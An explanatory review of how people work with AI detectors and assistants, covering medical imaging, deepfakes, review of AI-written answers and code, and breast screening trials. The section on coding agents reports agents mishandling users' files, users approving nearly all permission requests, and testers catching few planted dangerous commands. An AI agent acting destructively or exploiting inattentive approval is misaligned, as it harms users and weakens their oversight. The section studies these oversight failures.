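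Specialists haven't gained much from such explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, but this further increase was not significant.

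A more direct approach is to have the detector warn the expert when its verdict is unreliable. In work presented in late 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues sorted an AI's mammogram results into three zones. The AI's positive or negative prediction was reliable in two zones, and in the third the display advised radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports an average hit rate of 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

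Those are large gains, but the cases were very different from ordinary screening. When radiologists without AI called a mammogram normal, they were right only 66.4% of the time, so about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. In a real screening programme, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, that share would be under 1% even if radiologists missed every case. The study also found no significant difference in the false alarm rate or the AUC. It may have been too small to detect one, or the radiologists may have mostly become more willing to report cancer. Bahl has called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

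### Keeping the two judgments apart

All these displays leave the expert to decide how much weight to give the detector. An organisation can instead collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

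The earlier example of a 93% accurate detector and an 84% accurate expert shows why this might work. Over 10,000 cases, both are right in 7,812 and they disagree in 2,076. A second expert who is also right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would settle 1,744 of the disagreements correctly, raising accuracy to 95.6%, compared with 88.5% for the expert who yields in half of all disagreements and 93% for the detector alone. The second expert would have to read all 2,076 disputed cases, but would not see the 112 cases in which the first expert and the detector are both wrong.

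Real errors are not independent, so Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing sets of data, with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other subjects. It beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It did not always beat the AI alone. The two methods handled disagreements very differently:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI shown as advice | Second person breaks the tie |
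|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

The rule therefore protects less well against the AI's errors, partly because people tend to err on the same cases as the AI. It is more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the AI's rare errors are the disastrous ones, an organisation might still prefer the less accurate method.

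The comparison also favours the rule because the rule uses two people on disputed cases and the alternative uses one, so some of the gain may come from the second person. The tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, and the rule did worse than giving advice when the tie-breaker was one of the weaker performers. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. In real use, though, these experts would know that every case they saw was disputed, whereas the people in the data didn't know they were breaking a tie.

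### Asking the expert only when the detector is unsure

Decision referral saves experts' time by letting the detector decide the cases it is confident about. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom applied this to 41,469 old screening mammograms, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI was certain in 38% of the mammograms. Two radiologists had already read the rest in the usual way.

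| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Mammograms that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |

The AI was much better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87), so its uncertainty estimate was informative. But *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* points out that the data came from a single screening unit with one manufacturer's machines. The radiologists had also made their decisions while reading every mammogram, and might decide differently if they saw only the difficult ones. The AI would make 19% of recalls without a radiologist looking at the mammogram. Verboom suggests that women may find hybrid reading more acceptable if radiologists review those recalls too.

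In *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) tried a similar rule on altered photographs of faces. They averaged the detector's score with the confidence of each of 787 people, only 4% of whom analysed faces professionally. Under the conditional rule, they averaged the two only for the roughly 20% of images on which the detector was least confident.

| Accuracy | Half of images altered | A quarter altered |
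|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Detector alone | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of both on every image | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Average only when the detector was unsure | 79.1% | 79.8% |

Averaging in human judgments on every image made the detector worse, but doing so only where it was uncertain made it better. This supports limiting human judgment to the cases where it is most likely to help. But the detector was weak, since calling every image genuine would also have scored 75% on the second test. The detector had also narrowly classified as altered every image that went to a person, so adjusting its threshold might have achieved some of the same gain.

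### Separate roles, and what a rule leaves out

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should usually do different jobs. Rajpurkar explained in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In one of their models, the AI prepares the background from a patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work together on the rest.

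The first two models avoid automation bias in reading the image by giving the radiologist no verdict on it, but the AI then cannot catch a cancer the radiologist misses. An AI that summarises the records can still mislead by leaving something out. Rajpurkar and Topol offer these models as a framework and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

The main objection to fixed rules is that an expert may have decisive information that the detector lacks. Suppose a radiologist knows that a suspicious patch is a scar from an operation. Under the tie-breaking rule, a second radiologist who hasn't heard about the operation can agree with the AI and outvote the first. Telling the second radiologist about the operation would fix this but make the second opinion less independent. Under the Dutch rule, the radiologist may never see the case, because the AI's certainty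 is based only on the image.

The strength of this objection depends on how well experts use what they know. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes the same trade-off for judges, who can consider facts unavailable to an algorithm but do so inconsistently. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy only modestly. An organisation could let experts override the rule when they cite a specific fact that the detector lacked, and later check whether those exceptions were right.

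An expert who sees only selected cases also misses the ordinary cases that show what normal looks like, and can't notice the detector's confident mistakes. When the system was right 70% of the time, Zhou's students disliked a version of the checkpoint that hid every bag the system called safe. They trusted that version when the system was right 90% of the time, but even then it would have hidden three of every 30 forbidden items. Sending experts a random sample of the cases the detector decided alone would show them some ordinary cases and reveal some of its confident mistakes.

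### Which remedies have been tested on experts

The best-supported findings from experts working on realistic cases are mostly disappointing. Veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing an AI's depended on it less but were no more accurate. Pictures showing what an AI had based its verdict on gave clinicians and neurosurgeons little protection from its errors and little extra benefit. Drawing boxes on the image, deleting the AI's result and warning of uncertainty have produced encouraging results with radiologists, but only in small or artificial tests.

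The evidence for tie-breaking includes real judgments by dermatologists and endoscopists, and the evidence for letting the AI decide when it is certain includes real screening decisions. In both cases, researchers combined the judgments afterwards, so no expert worked under either rule. The evidence for showing prompts only after a first answer when prevalence is low, and against prompts on request and graded alarms, comes mainly from studies of students. Rajpurkar and Topol's separation of roles is still a proposal.

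## Detecting deepfakes and faults in AI-written work

Deepfakes change whenever a new generator comes out, because each generator leaves different traces, whereas breast tumours look much the same today as when engineers collected the images to train a detector. A forger can also keep adjusting a video until the available detectors pass it. A detector's test score may therefore not carry over to forgeries made with the next generator.

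In *Warning*, a 2023 study of forged speech, automated detectors separated real clips from forged ones perfectly under familiar conditions (an AUC of 1). Under unfamiliar conditions their AUC was 0.25, worse than guessing, because they tended to rate genuine clips as more suspicious than forged ones. People had an AUC of about 0.74, much worse than the detectors under familiar conditions and much better under unfamiliar ones. How far a listener should trust such a detector depends on whether the clip resembles the detector's training data, which the listener usually can't tell.

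The person checking also rarely learns whether they were right. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to recall a woman, but someone who lets a forged video through may never find out about the mistake. Even immediate feedback has limited value. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged audiovisual deepfakes again after feedback on each item. They improved but still made many errors, including some new ones.

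Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that systematic data on the prevalence of harmful AI-generated content remain limited. Without a figure for prevalence, nobody can say how likely a detector's alarm is to be correct.

### People and detectors on the same videos

In early 2025, an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. AI detectors failed to classify the forged versions correctly. The researchers suspected that the moving camera and the small, partly hidden face caused the failure, since standard test videos usually show well-lit faces from the front.

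The same group, Postiglione and colleagues, later compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them forged. One set, DF40, is a standard benchmark of YouTube videos. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things like drinking coffee, and the researchers made deepfakes of them with publicly available face-swapping software.

| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
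|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The average detector is a low standard to compare people with, because an organisation would choose a good one. The detectors' accuracy varied so widely on DF40 that the best probably beat most people, but nearly all of them did only about as well as guessing on the home videos.

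To combine the judgments, the researchers gave more weight to people and detectors that had been accurate on other videos, then averaged the two groups' results with equal weight. Adding detectors to the group of people raised accuracy by five percentage points on DF40 but did not raise it on the home videos. Most of the improvement over a single person came from asking several people (about six per video).

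Postiglione and colleagues found that in their most confident errors, people mostly took forgeries for real, while detectors mostly flagged real videos as forged. No video led to a high-confidence error by both groups. This is only weak evidence that the errors are independent, because on DF40 people's combined judgments produced only 19 such errors and the detectors' combined judgments produced one. With so few errors, an overlap would have been unlikely even if people and detectors tended to struggle with the same videos.

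The full combination made no high-confidence errors, partly because of how averaging works. The researchers counted an error as high-confidence if the rating was more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the people are off by 0.9 and the detectors by 0.3, the average is off by 0.6, so the verdict is still wrong but no longer counts as a high-confidence error.

The features that made videos hard to classify are better evidence that people and detectors make different errors. Detectors were more sensitive than people to image noise, colour balance and contrast. In the home videos, exaggerated facial expressions made people less accurate but the combined detectors more accurate.

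The detectors were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On DF40, their average confidence was 0.85 when right and 0.81 when wrong, on a scale starting at 0.5, while people's averages were 0.87 and 0.74. The detectors' two averages were even closer on the home videos. A rule that sends only the detector's uncertain cases to a person, as in the Dutch mammography simulation, would do little to pick out the detector's errors here.

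### What happens when people see the verdict

None of the 200 people saw a detector's output, so the combined accuracy of 94% does not measure how people would decide after seeing a detector call a video fake.

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detector of the time were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Participants who could see the detector's prediction were more accurate on average than either people or the detector alone, which makes this one of the clearer examples of complementarity in detection. However, seeing a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

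The participants and the detector had similar skill but made different mistakes, so they had much to gain from each other. The participants may also have had information that the detector lacked. *Is this real?* points out that some of the videos showed political figures, and viewers may know how a famous politician moves and talks. Both deepfakes and detectors have changed a great deal since the study, so the size of the benefit is mainly of historical interest.

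*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) found that people helped by an AI that was 90% accurate were right only 63% of the time. They agreed with the AI less when it was less accurate, so they had some sense of its quality, but they still preferred their own judgment too often.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found the same shortfall in a lie-detection experiment. People guided by a model with an AUC of 0.90 reached only 0.76. With a poor model (0.54), they reached 0.57. Calling a video a deepfake can also be an accusation, so people may hesitate to accept that verdict for similar reasons, though the experiment did not test this.

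Almost all of these participants were lay people. Postiglione and colleagues, for example, recruited theirs through an online research platform. Few published studies test forensic analysts, fact-checkers or journalists working with a deepfake detector, and results from volunteers may not predict how these professionals would perform. A journalist can phone the person in the video, look for the original footage or ask who first posted it. Experiments that only let people watch the clip leave out the evidence that a professional would probably rely on most.

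### Heat maps and exaggerated flaws

In the experiment with synthetic faces, heat maps helped people less than the detector's plain verdict did. Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the detector, an explanation that might help people decide when to believe it.

In *Deepfake Caricatures* (2022), Fosco, Josephs and colleagues magnified the flaws instead. Their software looks for places where the forgery has distorted a video and exaggerates the distortion, so a faint flicker around the mouth might become an obvious wobble. People detected far more deepfakes with these caricatures, even when they saw the video only briefly or paid little attention.

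A heat map shows people only where to look, whereas magnification makes the flaw itself easier to see. But magnification may also amount to a verdict that the video is fake, because a wobbling face looks fake whatever the cause. If the software magnified harmless noise in a genuine video, it could mislead people just as a false alarm does. Separate experiments tested the two methods, one on still images and the other on video, so a fair comparison would have to test both on the same forgeries. Magnification will also stop working if new generators leave no flaws to magnify.

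### Checking answers written by AI

A person reviewing an AI-written legal analysis or medical explanation looks for errors much as a baggage screener looks for knives. Unlike the screener, the reviewer also reads the AI's argument that the work is correct.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this kind of review in two experiments, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions alone and then again after talking to a language model that was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but copying the model's answers would have given them 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no clear advantage overall.

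In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they could investigate to check its answer.

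| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Online research alone (ten people) | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and list of questions, then research | 73% |

People were no more accurate when they saw GPT-4's answer and then did their own research than when they did only one of the two. If GPT-4's errors and those of people doing their own research were independent, optimally weighting the two sets of answers would have raised accuracy to about 82%.

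Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer makes this easy because most of its statements may be true. Someone who confirms four of them may feel reassured about the whole answer even if a fifth is wrong.

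Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 tended to be wrong on questions where the evidence online is also misleading. Comparing how the ten people without AI did on those same questions would help separate the two explanations, although ten is very few. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The scores of those who saw the answers varied much less, so GPT-4 may have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards its own level.

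Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people can answer questions the model can't, and current models can answer far more than the ones in these experiments.

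### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers at software companies have long reviewed each other's code before it goes into a product. AI now writes much of that code, and reviewers have to keep up with it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84% of developers who often used AI said it did not reduce the time they spent on reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) to study 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months after the request, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total volume had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

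| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and even fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but it does not show that reviewers missed no more faults than before. For a fault to end in a reversal, several things have to happen:

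share of changes undone = share that are faulty × share of those missed in review × share of those noticed later × share of those undone instead of patched

Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, review misses 30% of the faults, someone later notices half of the missed ones, and the team undoes half of those. The team then undoes 0.75% of all changes. If review starts missing 60% of the faults, but people notice only a quarter of the missed ones because fewer people have read the code, the team still undoes 0.75% of all changes.

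Timing can also hide a problem. When output is growing quickly, dividing this month's reversals by this month's total changes makes the reversal rate look too low, because the reversals mostly undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code may take years to cause trouble.

Teams often patch a fault instead of undoing the change, so bug fixes are worth tracking too. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this test could not link a fix to the particular code it repaired.

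A better test would be to plant known faults in ordinary work, as airports do with images of weapons, and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers could also have experienced programmers thoroughly examine a random sample of approved changes.

### Approving what coding agents do

AI coding agents also run commands, delete files and install software, often after asking the user for permission. The user then has to spot the rare dangerous request among many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

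People can approve nearly every request without being careless, because nearly all the requests may deserve approval. To find out what people miss, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but 5% after 50 or more requests. People may stop reading after seeing many requests, though the testers who reached 50 may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

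An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so the testers and the check tended to miss the same ones. Blocking every command that either the check or a tester flagged would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures while promoting the automated check and gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. Even so, catching only one in seven clearly dangerous commands is a very poor result.

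Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, which was not reliably different from 67% among the others. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and they may not have noticed how little they read.

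Some requests do not contain the information users need to judge them, so closer attention would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the user sees only the file's name, and the file can contain any instructions.

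Users may do better when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users rejecting plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. It is unknown whether they interrupt at the right moments, because usage records show when someone stopped an agent but not which harmful actions they failed to stop.

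## Breast cancer screening, from early computer aids to trials of AI

Misses are better documented in breast screening than in work with coding agents, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks usually turns up later and is listed in a cancer registry. American radiologists have worked with detectors since the late 1990s, so researchers have more than 25 years of everyday use to study. They have changed their conclusions about this pairing several times, partly because the software improved and partly because they changed what they measured.

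### Approval on tests of the software

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. The software marked suspicious spots. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the marked spots and decide whether any needed further tests.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) explain that the early studies supporting computer-aided detection (CAD) measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. One widely used program marked about 90% of the cancers. This figure indicates how much CAD could help if radiologists acted on every correct mark and otherwise read the mammograms as they would without CAD.

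The same program put an average of about two marks on each woman's mammograms, nearly all of them false alarms. According to Lehman and colleagues, CAD would at best let radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, they would have to act on its mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 others.

A 2003 experiment with 19 radiologists, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, measured decisions instead of marks. It used hard cancers that radiologists had missed at an earlier screening. With CAD, the hit rate rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of healthy women recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without CAD, so the radiologists could have found the extra cancers by recalling women on weaker evidence.

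CAD spread anyway. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased what it paid for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The cost was over $400 million a year.

### What happened in practice

The first large study of CAD in everyday use covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three American states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time, so researchers could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The table also gives d′, calculated from the published rates.

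| Comparison | Hit rate without and with CAD | False alarm rate without and with CAD | d′ without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after | 80.4%, 84.0% | 9.8%, 12.8% | 2.15, 2.13 |
| 66 facilities | 87.3%, 85.3% | 8.6%, 8.4% | 2.51, 2.43 |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6%, 83.3% | 10.4%, 9.3% | 2.52, 2.29 |

At the seven facilities, CAD had much the same effect as in the 2003 experiment. Radiologists recalled more women and ordered about 20% more biopsies, but they found cancer at almost the same rate (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after). The rise in the hit rate could be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. An analysis of all 43 facilities, which adjusted for differences between patients and radiologists, gave a less favourable result. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

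The extra false alarms seem to have become less common over time. A later study of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that the false alarm rate rose by only half a percentage point at centres that introduced CAD. Lehman and colleagues found no rise. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss CAD's marks, as airport screeners dismiss alarms that are usually wrong.

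The last row of the table suggests that using CAD did harm, whereas ignoring it would only have wasted money. The 107 radiologists in that row read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site, and their hit rate was lower with CAD. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms with it, as we would expect if they took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

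That result is uncertain because the radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. The sites with and without CAD may also have had different patients. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result, but they consider the overall lack of benefit well established, and their data support that conclusion.

### How gains and losses can cancel

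In a British experiment, 50 professionals, 30 of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD made no significant difference to their average hit rate or false alarm rate. Such a result can mean that CAD had no effect, or that it helped in some cases and harmed in others. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, who came to mammography from software reliability and psychology, looked for evidence of the second possibility in the experiment's data.

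The software had missed too few cancers in that experiment to show how people responded to its misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. These were real errors, but far more frequent than usual. Twenty readers from the original experiment used CAD on this set, and 19 other readers worked without it.

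| Share of cancers recalled | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |

Readers with CAD fell furthest behind those without it on cancers that the software had left unmarked, where the gap was 25 points. Part of that gap probably has nothing to do with CAD. The readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with CAD also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. If those nine points roughly measure the difference between the groups, subtracting them leaves a gap of about 16 points on unmarked cancers.

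Of the ten readers with CAD who later filled in a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than in the original experiment because fewer were distracting. These five had apparently not noticed that the software was missing two-thirds of the cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers used the absence of marks as evidence that a woman was healthy. This is a sensible inference when the software puts marks on so many healthy women, but its designers had meant the marks only as a reminder to look at certain places. The average effect on the hit rate then depends on how often the software marks a cancer:

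change in hit rate = share of cancers marked × gain on marked cancers − share unmarked × loss on unmarked cancers

Suppose that readers always respond to the software in the same way, with a correct mark raising their hit rate by 2 percentage points and a missing mark lowering it by 8. If the software marks 80% of cancers, the gain and the loss are both 1.6 points, and the average hit rate doesn't change. If it marks 95%, the average rises by 1.5 points. On a test set in which it marks only a third, the average falls by 4.7 points.

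The effect of CAD can also differ between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports a second analysis of the original experiment. The analysis grouped the cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD, and the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases without it. CAD raised the hit rate of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones, most of which the software had also missed.

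The large loss barely affects the average because it applies to so few readings. Readings of easier cancers by weaker readers make up 66% of the total and raise the overall hit rate by about 1.1 points. Readings of difficult cancers by the best readers make up 3% and lower it by 0.4 points. If half of the readers had been as good as those six, and half of the cancers had been difficult, the same two effects would have lowered the overall hit rate by about 3 points, assuming no effect on the other combinations of reader and cancer. A hospital with excellent radiologists might therefore miss more cancers with a detector that appeared harmless in an experiment with average readers.

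The evidence that CAD hindered the best readers is weak, however. The loss amounts to about 13 decisions by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects appeared. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings they compared with the aided ones, so luck may have inflated the unaided results. Without CAD, the six found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers found 29%. If the six were no better than the rest, their hit rate would have dropped by about 11 points in another round of reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that selecting readers this way distorted their results much, because a reader's overall discrimination was only weakly related to their hit rate. They call the analysis exploratory.

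### Replacing the second reader

In European screening programmes, where two people usually read each mammogram, a detector can also be useful if it makes one reader as accurate as two. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues tested this in a British trial with 31,057 women, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers without it found 87.7%. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

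This result is consistent with the American ones, because the American studies tested whether a radiologist did better with CAD than without it, while the British trial tested whether CAD could replace a second reader.

The Swedish MASAI trial addressed a similar question about modern AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women were randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. Only the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, had a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

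The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had nearly finished reading and turned them on. The researchers hoped that knowing how common cancer was at each score would make radiologists less willing to recall women with low scores and more willing to recall women with high scores. This "beneficial bias" would make deliberate use of the prevalence effect.

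The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
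| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The figures for interval cancers, hits and false alarms come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and had a higher hit rate with no more false alarms. The rates correspond to a d′ of 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it, so the improvement was not just a shift in criterion like the one early CAD produced.

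### What "non-inferior" means

The trial's main purpose was to check that the new arrangement did not miss too many cancers. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method may be, then test whether the data rule out anything worse. MASAI's limit was 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval was just inside the limit, so the AI arrangement met the test for non-inferiority.

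Passing doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes both a decrease and an increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, at 82 women compared with 93, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

The increase in cancers found at screening is much firmer evidence but harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding these early is the point of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case treating them was unnecessary.

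Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and both groups had the same number of low-grade tumours that had not spread. But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. If the AI group has fewer cancers than the other group in the next round of screening, radiologists probably found the extra ones early.

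The results may also depend on the setting. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms.

### Other studies of AI in screening

The German PRAIM study, published in 2025, was larger but not randomised. It included 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not they used AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3).

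The radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI. The researchers corrected for known differences between mammograms read with and without it, but they could not rule out others. Still, PRAIM and MASAI both showed a benefit even though they used AI differently, which makes it less likely that the benefit depends on one product or one country.

Neither study shows how well the AI would have done by itself. A Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower comes closer. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists. But the AI was alone only for the first reading. Two radiologists with access to its information then discussed the suspicious cases and decided which women to recall.

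Researchers draw different conclusions about what AI can replace. Fredrik Strand, senior author on Dembrower's study, considers it safe to say that AI can replace some radiologist readings. Jessie Gommers, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, says that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Both can be right, since removing one of two readers is a much smaller change than removing both.

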